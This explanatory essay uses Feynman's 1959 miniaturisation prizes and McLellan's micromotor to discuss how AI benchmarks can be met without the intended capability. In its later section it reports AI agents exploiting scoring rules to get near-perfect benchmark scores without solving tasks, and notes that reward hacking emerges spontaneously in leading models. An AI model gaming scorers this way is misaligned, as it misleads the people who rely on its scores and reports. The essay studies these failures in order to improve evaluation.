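# What Feynman's 1959 motor prize teaches about AI benchmarks and prizes

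## What did Feynman offer in 1959, and what was the prize for?

In December 1959, the American physicist Richard Feynman offered $1,000 for the first working electric motor no bigger than a cube 1/64 of an inch on a side. He hoped the size limit would force someone to invent new ways of making things. Within a year, an engineer named William McLellan won the prize using existing tools. Something similar can happen whenever people set a numerical target and treat reaching it as proof of something larger. Artificial intelligence (AI) research relies heavily on such targets, in the form of test scores and prize conditions.

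Feynman offered two prizes of $1,000 each in a lecture on 29 December 1959, at the annual meeting of the American Physical Society. The meeting was held at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he was a professor. His subject was how to make and control very small things. *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (Toumey, 2008) quotes a listener who remembered that the audience was amused and mostly took the talk for a joke. Two months later, Caltech's magazine printed a transcript made from a tape, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), which is the text people usually quote. The offer is in its last lines.

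### The two offers

Feynman offered one prize, for writing, to the first person who could copy everything printed on one book page into "an area 1/25,000 smaller in linear scale", so that an electron microscope could still read it. He took the figure from his calculation earlier in the lecture that a pinhead, a sixteenth of an inch across, would have the area of all the pages of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* if its diameter were enlarged 25,000 times. At that reduction, the finest dots in the encyclopaedia's pictures would still be about 32 atoms wide, so there would be enough metal to write with. A page 15 centimetres wide would shrink to 6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Tom Newman, a Stanford student, won the prize in 1985.

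The other prize was for "a rotating electric motor which can be controlled from the outside" and which, not counting the wires that bring in the current, "is only 1/64 inch cube". That limit is 397 micrometres on each side, or about 0.0625 cubic millimetres. Feynman had begun the lecture by dismissing the small motors that people kept telling him about, which were the size of a little fingernail. If the fingernail is a centimetre across, he was asking for a motor about 25 times smaller in each dimension.

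Both sentences are imprecise. Read strictly, a thing that is "1/25,000 smaller" has shrunk by only one part in 25,000. The motor's limit changes if "cube" becomes "cubed", as it did when Engineering and Science (1960), the Caltech magazine, reported McLellan's success and printed the limit as 1/64th inch "cubed". A cube with a volume of 1/64 of a cubic inch is a quarter of an inch on a side and has 4,096 times the volume of the one Feynman meant. Anyone who had sat through the lecture knew what he meant in both cases, but only because the rest of the lecture made it clear.

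Feynman said he wanted to offer the motor prize if he could phrase it without getting into "a mess of arguments about definitions", but he never settled on a phrasing. In a November 1960 letter to McLellan, published in *Perfectly Reasonable Deviations from the Beaten Track* (Feynman, 2005), he explained that he had delayed in order to find a wording that would prevent legal arguments, an organisation to act as judge, and an answer to some tax questions. He worried that somebody would bring in a drop of mercury, pulsing under the influence of magnets outside it, and call it a motor.

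It is unclear whether Feynman made a formal offer. In the 1960 text, he states only an "intention to offer" the page prize, and *Tiny Tale Gets Grand* (1986), in Engineering and Science, later made the same point about the motor prize. The wording is firmer, "I hereby offer", in Feynman (1992), *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, a journal reprint of a chapter from a 1961 book. This is odd, because by 1961 Feynman had already told McLellan that he did not intend to pay the page prize.

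### A prize and not a bet

In a common retelling, Feynman bet that nobody could build a motor less than 400 micrometres on a side, and lost. One online version cites a student's physics term paper. Nanowerk's *Ten things you should know about nanotechnology* also refers to a bet.

Feynman offered prizes in the lecture, and nobody staked anything against him. He said he did not expect the prizes to "wait very long for claimants", and he did not say that the motor was impossible. Time's *The Feynman Awards*, a news report from the weeks of the award, describes him as offering two prizes "impetuously" and mentions no wager. In *Feynman's incentive prizes*, a letter to a physics magazine, Newman's supervisor Pease (2011) classes both offers as incentive prizes, also called inducement prizes, which a sponsor announces in advance for whoever first meets a condition. Pease adds that the money rarely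 pays for the research but does give people an incentive.

McLellan's motor bore out Feynman's prediction that claimants would come soon. If Feynman had bet against the motor, McLellan's success would have proved him wrong. The bet story has some basis, though. Feynman told McLellan that he had been sure the motor was "small enough that you couldn't do it directly", meaning without some new technique in between. He was wrong about that, but the belief was about how people would have to build the motor, and it appears nowhere in the offer.

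The retellings also get the scale wrong when they call the device a nanomotor. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and Feynman's limit was almost 400,000 nanometres. Caltech Archives' *The McLellan micromotor photographed under a microscope* (1960) correctly calls it a micromotor. The gold and platinum rods that chemists made in 2004, an early example of a synthetic nanomotor, are two micrometres long, about 1/200 of the prize limit. The word "nanotechnology" also came later, in 1974, according to Live Science's *Richard Feynman gives a fun little lecture*.

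### Hands that build smaller hands

The lecture contains one fairly detailed idea for building the motor indirectly. Workers in atomic energy plants could not touch radioactive material, so they used master-slave hands, in which a person moved a set of levers and mechanical hands some distance away copied the movement. Feynman wanted an electrical version, in which the levers would drive small motors at the far end, and he wanted skilled machinists to build the slave hands at a quarter of the usual size.

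An operator would use those hands to make a quarter-size lathe and other quarter-size tools, then use these tools to make another set of hands, one-sixteenth of full size. The operator would connect the original levers directly to the new hands and repeat the process.

The straight connection avoids the shaking that builds up in a chain of pantographs. A pantograph, a frame of hinged rods that copies a movement at a smaller size, can shrink it by more than a factor of four in one step. But if one pantograph drives a second, which drives a third, the chain soon becomes useless, because the looseness in every joint adds shaking that grows relative to the work.

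Tools can also lose accuracy at each smaller scale. A small lathe made with a larger one may be rougher for its size than the original. Feynman therefore had the operator stop at every level and restore the precision, using methods that don't require a better tool. The operator can grind the lead screw, the long thread that moves a lathe's cutting tool, against nuts, reversing them repeatedly until the irregularities wear off. To make flat surfaces, the operator rubs three plates together in pairs. Two plates could settle into a matching bulge and hollow, but three can all fit one another only if they are all flat. Feynman called the whole process "a very long and very difficult program".

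One tiny lathe can make only so many parts, so he also proposed building ten sets of the first small hands, all controlled by the same levers, and having each set build ten of the next size. The table below gives the numbers for each step. The last column, which is not in the lecture, shows how wide a one-inch motor would be if it were shrunk by the same steps.

| Step | Scale | Sets of hands | A one-inch motor becomes |
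|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 10 | 6.35 mm |
| 2 | 1/16 | 100 | 1.59 mm |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1,000 | 0.397 mm |
| 4 | 1/256 | 10,000 | 0.099 mm |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 100,000 | 0.025 mm |
| 6 | 1/4,096 | 1,000,000 | 0.006 mm |

Six steps give a lathe very close to the one "four thousand times smaller than usual" that Feynman describes. He got this figure by imagining a shrunken car. If the parts of a full-size car must be accurate to 4/10,000 of an inch, and the smallest workable error is about ten atoms, the car can shrink about 4,000 times, to a millimetre across.

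The million in the last row also matches the lecture, where Feynman next asks where he would put a million lathes. He then moves on to a billion, which would take three more rounds of tenfold copying, without explaining where the extra lathes come from. They would fit easily. A lathe at 1/4,000 scale contains one 64-billionth of the material in a full-size lathe, so a billion of them would need about 1.6 per cent of the material in one full-size lathe.

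The third row matches the size of the prize motor, since three steps down from an inch is exactly 1/64 of an inch. This may be coincidence, because Feynman never says that he picked the size this way, and 1/64 is also a standard fine division on a machinist's ruler. A motor still suited the programme, because the hands ran on motors and every level needed motors four times smaller than the last. Feynman warned that engineers would have to redesign the electrical parts and could not simply scale them down. For example, a large magnet contains millions of domains, small regions that are each magnetised in one direction, while a very small magnet may have room for only one.

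Feynman was not committed to the idea of the hands. He introduced them as a "weird possibility" and twice invited the audience to think of something better. The idea was also not wholly his. Toumey reports that shortly before the lecture, a friend told Feynman about a 1942 science fiction story by Robert Heinlein in which an inventor builds such devices. When Feynman returned to the subject in 1983, he doubted that the technique was sensible. The hands are the best surviving evidence of what he thought a new technique might look like, but they should not be treated as a hidden condition of the prize.

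### What the money was for

Some of Feynman's reasons for working on small things were playful. He said people might do it just for fun, and proposed that one laboratory send another a tiny motor and get it back with something fitted inside the shaft. He wanted schoolchildren to take an interest, and imagined two Los Angeles high schools competing to write on a pin. He also made an economic case, mostly about computers, which then filled whole rooms and would have to become much smaller to get much faster. He was less sure about small moving machines, which he said "may or may not be useful" but would be fun to make.

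Feynman introduced the prizes directly after discussing high schools, as an incentive for listeners who would be motivated only by economics, not by fun. He doesn't discuss technique in that passage. To win the motor prize, a person had to be the first to make a working, rotating electric motor that could be controlled from the outside and fit inside the cube. The prize set no limits on method or cost and did not require the winner to build a second motor.

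The evidence that Feynman hoped for new technique comes from his letter to McLellan, where he admitted to being "only slightly disappointed" that the motor had not required any. His daughter Michelle, who edited the letters, says in her introduction to this one that he had hoped to encourage new technology. Both statements date from after the result, so they call for some caution. Still, the hope fits his remark about having set the size too small for direct work, and it fits the lecture, most of which is about how one might make things that nobody could yet make. He seems to have relied on the size limit to require new technique, and never wrote that condition down. He worried about a false motor, the mercury drop, but gave no sign of worrying that someone would make a real one by ordinary methods.

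### Letter and intent

Three terms help apply this example to AI. The threshold is the measurable condition for success in a prize, wager or test. For the motor, it is the 1/64 inch limit and the wording around it. The letter of the threshold is what it literally requires, and the intent is what its author wanted it to achieve or show.

Feynman gave an example from computing in the same lecture. He said that no machine of the time could recognise a person in a photograph as someone it had been shown before, "unless it is exactly the same picture". He himself could recognise a face from a different distance or in a different light.

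Phones can now recognise their owners' faces, which machines could not do in 1959. Suppose that a phone maker wants to know whether its face recognition is good enough to sell. It collects 10,000 photographs of faces and a rule for scoring the answers. This is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. The maker sets the threshold at 99 per cent correct. The letter of the requirement is a score of 99 per cent on these 10,000 photographs. The intent is that the phone should unlock for its owner and nobody else, even in the rain or when the owner wears new glasses. A capability is an ability that carries over to new cases of the same kind, beyond the items in the test. A program that had only stored the 10,000 photographs with their answers would score 100 per cent, but it could not recognise the phone's owner.

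## How was the motor prize won, and did it bring the new methods Feynman wanted?

William McLellan brought the winning motor to Feynman's laboratory in a big grocery carton. Feynman wrote to him on Tuesday 15 November 1960 about seeing the motor on "Saturday", so the visit was on 12 November, ten and a half months after the lecture.

Engineering and Science (1960) told the story the following month. Since the magazine had printed Feynman's lecture, inventors had interrupted him on most days, usually with "a very large small motor". McLellan's carton seemed to hold another. Feynman wearily agreed to look, but warned McLellan that there was no money in it because he had never got around to setting up the prize he had planned. McLellan, who had taken on the problem for the challenge, didn't mind, and he lifted a microscope out of the carton.

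Feynman looked through the microscope while McLellan set the rotor going, and the two of them spent most of the afternoon running the motor. That night Feynman's conscience began to bother him, and he sent McLellan a cheque for $1,000. This account comes from a playful article in a college magazine, so some details may be embellished. But Feynman's letter confirms that he had told McLellan beforehand that no formal prize existed, and that he paid anyway.

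By then the size limit had allowed Feynman to turn away oversized motors without arguing about what counts as a motor. He had once hoped to find an organisation to act as judge, but he judged the winning motor himself, with a microscope, in an afternoon.

McLellan had graduated from Caltech in 1950 and was a senior engineer at Electro-Optical Systems, a research firm in Pasadena. He built the motor there during his lunch hours over two and a half months, a little over 50 hours in total if he used every working day. The magazine lists his tools as a microscope, a watchmaker's lathe and a toothpick. Time adds a micro-drill press and says he sharpened the toothpicks. The finished motor had 13 parts and weighed 250 micrograms.

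### How the motor turns

The motor's parts included four coils with 21 turns of wire each, a quartz bearing and a tiny rotor, according to Pasadena Now, a local news site that covered the McLellan estate's gift of the motor to a museum. Time reported that the motor worked on the same "synchronous" principle as motors weighing thousands of pounds.

In the simplest synchronous motor with four coils, the coils sit at the four points of a compass around the rotor, a magnetised disc on a shaft. The north and south coils form one pair, and the east and west coils form another. Each pair carries an alternating current, and the current in the east-west pair runs a quarter of a cycle behind that in the north-south pair.

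When the north-south current is at its peak, the east-west current is zero, and the magnetic field across the disc points north. A quarter of a cycle later the currents have swapped, and the field points east. It then turns to the south, the west and back to the north, passing through the directions in between when both pairs of coils carry current. The field therefore rotates once per cycle, although the coils never move. Like a compass needle, the disc turns to line up with the field, and it keeps turning as the field rotates.

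The disc always trails slightly behind the field. If it lags by an angle δ, the field twists it forward with a torque of mB sin δ, where m is the strength of the magnet and B the strength of the field. A heavier load makes the disc lag further, which increases the torque until the lag reaches 90 degrees. Beyond that the torque falls, and the disc drops out of step and stalls. Below 90 degrees, the disc turns at exactly the speed of the field, which is why engineers call the motor synchronous. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, give the speed of McLellan's motor as 2,000 revolutions per minute. For a disc with one north and one south pole, that requires a current of about 33 cycles per second.

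This design has a big advantage at small sizes. An ordinary battery motor needs sliding contacts that keep reversing the current in a spinning coil. A synchronous motor with a magnet for a rotor needs no electrical connection to the moving part, because the power supply reverses the current. Feynman had asked for a motor "controlled from the outside" and had excluded the lead-in wires from the size limit, so the supply and anything else beyond those wires could be as large as the builder liked.

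McLellan may not even have used electronics. According to an unattributed comment reproduced by WordlessTech, a technology blog, he built a much larger copy of the motor and wired each of its coils to the matching coil on the small one. Turning the large rotor by hand generated currents that produced the right sequence of fields in the small motor. The comment is weak evidence, but the arrangement would work, and McLellan certainly had a model 100 times larger than the motor, which he showed to visiting high school students that December.

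### How big was it?

Published accounts disagree about the size of the motor, and one of them is badly wrong. To check them against the motor's weight, the last column of the table shows how dense a 250-microgram cube of each size would be. These densities are this report's own calculations, not figures from the sources.

| Source | Size given | In micrometres | Density of a 250-microgram cube |
|---|---|---|---|
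| Engineering and Science | 1/64 inch | 397 | 4.0 g/cm³ |
| Time | 0.015 inch square | 381 | 4.5 g/cm³ |
| Freitas and Merkle | fits inside a 0.4 mm cube | 400 | 3.9 g/cm³ |
| Pasadena Now | 0.006 inch in diameter | 152 | 71 g/cm³ |

Copper has a density of about 9 grams per cubic centimetre and iron about 8, so a density near 4 is reasonable for metal parts with gaps between them. Nothing on Earth has a density of 71, since osmium, the densest element, reaches only about 23. The 0.006 inches therefore cannot be the size of the whole motor, though it may be the diameter of the rotor.

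The same article gives the thickness of the wire as two thousandths of an inch, or 51 micrometres. Copper wire that thick weighs about 18 micrograms per millimetre, so 84 turns of it would weigh nearly as much as the whole motor, even if McLellan had wound them with no space in the middle. Wire one two-thousandth of an inch thick, about 13 micrometres, would fit easily, so somebody may have misstated the fraction.

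The two published power figures for McLellan's motor probably both describe the power going in. Time says that the motor ran on a thousandth of a watt, and Pasadena Now gives its output as a millionth of a horsepower, which is three quarters of a thousandth of a watt. If both were right, the motor would have been 75 per cent efficient, which seems too high for its size. Freitas and Merkle describe a somewhat larger motor, 0.7 millimetres across, that the Japanese company Nippondenso built in 1994 for a car the size of a grain of rice. By their figures, it took in 60 thousandths of a watt and delivered less than half a thousandth, making it less than 1 per cent efficient.

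By Time's own figure, the motor was only 4 per cent narrower than the limit, though Time also says that it "easily" met Feynman's specifications. McLellan seems to have made it about as large as the rules allowed, so the motor shows that his methods could reach 1/64 of an inch, but not how much smaller he could have built.

### How hard was it?

McLellan's tools sound ordinary, but his motor was hard to build. In January 2025, Hackaday's *Building The Feynman Motor That Fits Through A Sewing Needle's Eye* reported on an attempt to reproduce it by Chronova Engineering, a YouTube channel. The rotor shaft is 90 micrometres in diameter, about as thick as a human hair, and the maker had to wind four coils from extremely thin wire. This first attempt mostly failed, even with modern optics and materials.

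One failed first attempt does not prove much. McLellan may also have ruined several motors during those lunch hours, and he had professional experience of working at small sizes. Still, the failure is a useful reminder that a job can be hard even when the tools for it already exist, because much of what McLellan needed was skill.

McLellan could also build more than one motor. Science Museum Group's *Micromotor Module made by William McLellan*, a catalogue entry from London, describes a motor from 1960 with the serial number 5. Verlaque, in *World's Smallest Motor*, says that the Pasadena Museum of History has the original and that Caltech and the Smithsonian have copies. The prize required only one working motor, so the copies are better evidence of a repeatable ability than the win. That ability was McLellan's, though, and his method did not become one that other people could use, at least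 judging by the evidence from 2025.

A reader's comment under the Hackaday article suggests that Feynman would have got his new technique if he had asked for a motor of 1/100 of an inch, which has about a quarter of the volume of a 1/64-inch one. That may be right, but McLellan might equally have built the smaller motor without a new technique by spending another few months of lunch hours on it. Feynman knew a good deal about the subject, and he had been confident that 1/64 of an inch was small enough to require a new technique.

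### What Feynman told McLellan

Nanooze's *All About Nano Manufacturing* (2023), a Cornell University magazine for children, gives the popular version of what happened next. Feynman had hoped for revolutionary technology, but "alas", McLellan used conventional machining and a steady hand. This version suggests that McLellan's win more or less defeated the purpose of the prize. The best test of that view is the letter Feynman sent with the cheque, printed on pages 116 and 117 of *Perfectly Reasonable Deviations from the Beaten Track*.

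Feynman begins by admiring the motor, saying he can't stop thinking about it and asking how anyone could make it so small. He then explains why he never set up the prize formally and mentions his fear of the mercury drop.

The worry about the mercury drop is a good one. In the lecture, Feynman first asked for "an operating electric motor", then immediately corrected this to "a rotating electric motor", which excludes a drop that only pulses. But a determined claimant could have found a way to make the drop spin. The phrase "controlled from the outside" would then have helped the claimant, because the magnets driving the drop could sit outside the cube and not count towards the motor's size. Feynman would have had to argue that a drop of mercury isn't a motor, which is the sort of argument he wanted to avoid.

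There was no such argument about McLellan's motor. It had coils, a bearing and a rotor, all inside the cube, and it turned. Feynman told McLellan that it was "exactly what I had had in mind when I wrote the article". The magazine's version, that the motor was exactly what he had asked for, covers only the letter of the threshold. What Feynman had in mind was at least part of the intent behind it, so by his own account the motor itself satisfied both.

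Feynman mentions his slight disappointment that the task had needed no "major new technique" only after handing over the prize. He doesn't suggest that McLellan should have used one. In the next sentence he attributes the error to his own estimate of how small was small enough, and congratulates McLellan for proving him wrong. The word "major" also leaves room for the minor techniques that McLellan must have worked out for himself, such as how to wind a coil narrower than a pinhead.

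Feynman's behaviour suggests that he was no more disappointed than he let on, although people are polite in letters of congratulation and he may have hidden some of it. He sent the cheque within three days, even though he had told McLellan before looking at the motor that he had no obligation to pay. He had married seven weeks earlier and bought a house, and the Caltech magazine reported that he did not have another $1,000 to spare. If he had thought that McLellan had dodged the point of the contest, he had a good excuse for keeping his money.

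McLellan won the prize fairly and gave Feynman the machine he had pictured, but without the new technique that Feynman had hoped for and never written into the offer. This is a literal win, meaning a success that meets the stated condition but not all of the intent. The term does not imply that the winner did anything wrong. The person who set the threshold wrongly predicted that nobody could meet it without a new technique.

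### The page that did need a new method

Feynman's prediction was right for his other prize, the page prize. In the lecture he said of writing as small as that prize required, "We have no standard technique to do this now." Patient work with hand tools could not have produced it.

The page had to shrink 25,000 times from its ordinary printed size, while the motor had to be only about 25 times smaller, at a rough estimate, than the smallest motors of 1959, which were the size of a fingernail. Comparing the two figures directly is unfair because they have such different starting points.

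A fairer starting point for the page is a device Feynman mentioned in the lecture that could write the Lord's Prayer on the head of a pin. At the scale that won the prize, a pinhead has room for about 57,000 pages, or some 23 million words at 400 words a page. The prayer has about 70 words. If it filled the pinhead, winning the prize required writing over 300,000 times denser, or 500 to 600 times smaller in each direction. By this rough estimate, the page was still about twenty times as big a jump as the motor.

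In 1985, Tom Newman wrote a page of text 5.9 micrometres square using electron-beam lithography, which draws a pattern in a thin film with a fine beam of electrons. He chose the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities*, according to a January 1986 article in *Engineering and Science*. He swept a beam about five nanometres wide across a thin plastic membrane, then dissolved the exposed parts in ethanol. In his letter to Newman, Feynman marvelled that each dot was only about 60 atoms across.

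Newman needed a new method to meet the size limit, so the limit did rule out older ones, but it did not create the method he used. The magazine reports that researchers in Germany were already using an electron beam for fine writing a few months after the lecture. Feynman acknowledged in his letter that other people had apparently made marks as small or smaller, and that nobody had tried to print a whole page.

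Existing machines drew patterns too slowly to be useful for making computer chips, and Newman's doctoral research, which the US Army paid for, was about speeding them up. He designed a system that scanned an array of beams over a surface and switched each one on and off separately, like a dot-matrix printer. He was already looking for a pattern to demonstrate the system when another student, Ken Polasko, showed him Feynman's lecture and suggested trying for the prize. A page of text appealed to Newman because letters come in so many shapes.

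The prize did prompt a careful demonstration, which built on years of work that the Army had funded for other reasons. Newman got a good start in a weekend, then needed about a month of concentrated work to make the page legible. His supervisor, Fabian Pease, said that text had been "tougher than we had thought" and an excellent technological exercise. Reading the page was also hard. Ann Marshall, of Stanford's Center for Materials Research, had to tune an electron microscope before anyone could make out the words.

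The 25-year wait is weak evidence about what a well-advertised prize with its money set aside would have achieved, because Feynman and the Caltech magazine had jokingly discouraged people from trying to win. Time printed Feynman's warning to McLellan not to "start writing small", and the magazine appealed to anyone working on the page to "TAKE YOUR TIME! WORK SLOWLY! RELAX!" A reader in the 1960s could reasonably have concluded that the prize was no longer on offer. Newman sent Feynman a telegram to ask whether anyone had collected it.

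Feynman told Newman that the page had "certainly satisfied my idea of what I wanted to give a prize for", and this time he mentioned no disappointment.

### What came of the prizes

McLellan built the motor because of Feynman's prize challenge, and there is no sign that he would have built it otherwise. He had no use for it. Both Pasadena accounts include his suggestion that it could run the merry-go-round in a flea circus.

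It is much harder to find any new technique that came from the prize, partly because Feynman offered the money only to the first person to build the motor. Once McLellan had won, nobody could earn anything by building the same motor in a more interesting way. Feynman did not follow up with a smaller size limit.

McLellan's method was also unsuited to making small machines in enormous numbers, which was what Feynman had wanted most in his lecture. At 50 hours of expert work at a microscope per motor, a million motors would take 50 million hours. By contrast, Feynman's scheme of mechanical hands building smaller hands was supposed to multiply its output at every step.

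The lecture had little visible effect on scientists for a long time. Toumey searched the Science Citation Index, which tracks citations between papers, and found three citations of the lecture in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. The yearly count first reached double figures in 1992. The early papers he describes used the lecture to discuss electron microscopes and computers. A 1969 paper dismissed the lecture's ideas about storing information in single atoms as "completely vacuous so far as the real world is concerned".

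These counts are rough, as Toumey stresses. The index sometimes misspells Feynman's name, the set of journals it covers changes over time, and it missed at least one important article from 1979 that discussed the lecture at length. Citation counts would also miss an engineer who read the condensed version that Popular Science ran in 1960 and then tried something. Even so, seven citations in two decades is very few for a lecture that people now describe as the start of a field.

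Toumey also wrote to scientists behind the inventions that made it possible to see and move single atoms. The most important of these inventions was the scanning tunnelling microscope, which traces a surface with a needle-sharp tip. Four of the scientists replied, and all said that the lecture had not influenced this work. Heinrich Rohrer, who invented the microscope with Gerd Binnig, said that neither of them had heard of the lecture until a couple of years after their first publication. The only experiment Toumey lists as directly inspired by the lecture is Newman's page.

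Verlaque's claim that Feynman's challenge "effectively ushered in the field of nanotechnology" gives the prize too much credit, because the people who built the field's main instruments were not following Feynman's lead.

New ways of making tiny motors came about a quarter of a century after the prize was offered, from microelectronics rather than from the contest. Science News' *The Little Engines That Couldn't* traces them to veterans of the microelectronics industry, who began making simple micromachines in the late 1970s. According to the American Physical Society's *Tiny Machines*, not much happened after McLellan's motor until engineers turned to chip-making methods in the mid-1980s.

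Chip makers build in flat layers. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, shine light on the film through a patterned mask, wash away part of it and etch the areas the film no longer protects. To make a moving part, they lay down a temporary layer, form the part on top, and then dissolve the temporary layer to free the part. Nobody has to assemble the parts by hand, and one wafer can carry thousands of motors.

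The new motors also used electric charge instead of coils, because coils are awkward to make in flat layers. A toothed rotor sits inside a ring of electrodes, and a voltage on some of the electrodes pulls the nearest teeth towards them. A controller then switches the voltage to the next electrodes along, and the rotor follows.

Live Science's *The World's Smallest Motor* credits Richard Muller and colleagues at Berkeley with the first operating micromotor, in 1988. McLellan's motor was 28 years older, so "first" holds only for motors made this way. Muller's was 100 micrometres across, about a quarter the width of McLellan's. Freitas and Merkle report that by 1990 such motors were turning about 250 times a second and lasting for about a million revolutions, or a little over an hour. Friction and sticking wore them out or jammed them. Feynman had predicted in 1959 that molecular attraction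 would make small parts stick together.

Feynman returned to the subject in February 1983, in a talk at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory called "Infinitesimal Machinery". Toumey quotes him as admitting that there had been "no progress" on very small machines and calling his own prediction about them "misguided". But he thought the means now existed. He said engineers could easily build motors one-fortieth the size of McLellan's in each dimension, or ten micrometres wide, and "make thousands of them at a time". Five years later, the motor from Muller's group was still ten times that wide, so "easily" was optimistic, but Feynman had picked the right technology.

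People were still building tiny machines by hand in 1994. Nippondenso's tiny car of that year had a motor nearly twice as wide as McLellan's, and people assembled the car's 24 parts one at a time under a microscope, using a tool meant for handling living cells. Each car cost more to make than a full-size luxury car.

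## In what ways can a threshold be met without the intended capability?

McLellan met Feynman's threshold with great skill and existing tools. There are at least six other ways to meet a threshold without the intended capability, and all seven can happen in AI research. They overlap, so several can contribute to one high score.

### Seven routes

Existing methods may already be good enough to meet the threshold, as they were for the motor. In 2024, the AlphaGeometry system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. It combined a program that works through the rules of geometry with a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which suggested extra points to add to the diagram. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*,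 replaced the network with random choice and also solved 25. With some rules of thumb for choosing the points, they solved 28. Their rule-following program was about twenty times faster than AlphaGeometry's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the network. Still, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reports that an algebraic technique from the 1970s solves 15 of the 30 by itself.

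The same thing happens in other sciences. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 prediction tasks from journal articles that had introduced new methods based on large neural networks. A language model, an AI system trained on text, wrote a quick and fairly simple program for each task. Twelve of the programs matched or beat the published result.

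Loose wording can let in something its author would never have accepted, like Feynman's drop of mercury. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found a case in an airline customer service test for AI agents, which can take actions such as changing a booking as well as answer questions. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. The test counts an empty reply as a refusal, so a program that returns only empty replies passes 38 per cent of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable language model of the time.

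A shortcut is a feature of the test items that lets a system find the right answers without the ability being tested. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as rules that work well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions, such as the real world. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice test where the options include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that never sees the question can pick the soda can because it is the only drink.

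Picking the right answer without seeing the question can also take some knowledge. A model might work out that the other items are hard to recycle, guess that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for a good reason. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) therefore argues that a high score from the options alone doesn't prove that a benchmark is flawed.

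Shortcuts can work even on a held-out test, whose questions the makers keep from competitors and out of training data. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the X-rays from the public practice questions of a chest X-ray benchmark and trained a small text-only model on the remaining text. On the held-out questions, the model beat the average radiologist and all the leading AI systems they compared it with. It hadn't seen those questions before, but their wording followed patterns it had learned from the practice questions.

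Removing shortcuts from a benchmark is difficult. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) examined GoldenSwag, a filtered version of an older benchmark. When shown only the answer options, an untrained guesser did worse on GoldenSwag than on the original, but a model trained to guess from the options did better.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where researchers publish many benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 38 per cent reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which models are more likely to have seen before. Asadi and colleagues found that models answered more accurately when the prompt named the dataset. That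 hints at contamination, although the name might only have helped models recall the usual form of such questions.

New questions can distinguish memorised answers from shortcuts, because a memorised answer works only for its original question, while a shortcut also works on new questions written in the same way.

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. Feynman and someone showing him a mercury drop could have agreed on what it did and argued only about whether to call it a motor. In a reward hack, the scorer records a success that never happened, as if McLellan had tampered with the microscope. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could get full marks on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten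 popular agent benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. These audits show that the weaknesses exist, but not how often ordinary competitors benefit from them.

A competitor can also reach a threshold by making many attempts or spending a lot of money. If a system solves a problem on average once in 20 independent tries, its chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Duan and colleagues' program works partly this way, trying one set of extra points after another until the rules produce a proof. Repeated attempts seem fair in geometry, where a program can check whether a proof is correct and discard the failures. They would be much less useful in medicine if a system made 100 diagnoses and nobody could tell which was right.

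Extra attempts don't always improve the result much. Ellington and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a trivial guess and the published result their simple programs closed. On a smaller set of nine tasks, one attempt closed 88 per cent of the gap on average, the best of five closed 90 per cent, and five hours of repeated work closed 96 per cent. With so few tasks, neither improvement was statistically significant.

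The last route is to report only the best of many private runs. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists selective reporting among the practices that weaken the link between a benchmark score and the ability behind it. Suppose a company gives a 100-question test to 20 versions of a system, each with an 80 per cent chance of answering any question correctly. Luck will typically move a score about four points up or down, so the best of the 20 will score about 87. If the company publishes only that score, the system looks better than it is, because running the winning version again would probably give a score of about 80. By contrast, a company that solved a problem by paying for 100 attempts could usually solve it again by paying for more.

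### Whose fault is it?

Most of these ways of meeting a threshold involve a misjudgement by the sponsor, the person or organisation that set it, and fewer require the competitor to do anything wrong.

| Route | What the sponsor misjudged | Is the competitor at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods | How hard the task was | No |
| Loose wording | What the words would let in | Only for pressing a claim they know the sponsor didn't mean |
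| Shortcut | What the items give away | Usually not, because training can find shortcuts without anyone's help |
| Contamination | How far the items would spread | Yes, if they knew or made no effort to check |
| Reward hacking | How secure the scoring was | Yes, if they knew and kept the score |
| Many attempts or great expense | Whether to limit attempts and cost | No, if they are open about the cost |
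| Best of many private runs | Whether to require every result | Yes, if they hide the other runs |

Reward hacking is an awkward case because an AI system may do it without anyone intending it. Wang and colleagues say that it emerges spontaneously in leading models. The developer becomes responsible on finding out, as a teacher does when a pupil has cheated.

If a developer accidentally collects the test answers in its training data along with millions of other web pages, the resulting score is no better as evidence of capability than if the developer had included them on purpose. Fault still matters when a sponsor is deciding whether to pay, or whom to trust next time.

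### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. They assume that people have such attributes, which they call constructs, and that these affect test results. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the construct it is said to measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that psychologists must investigate construct validity whenever no outcome or set of tasks fully defines the quality they want to measure.

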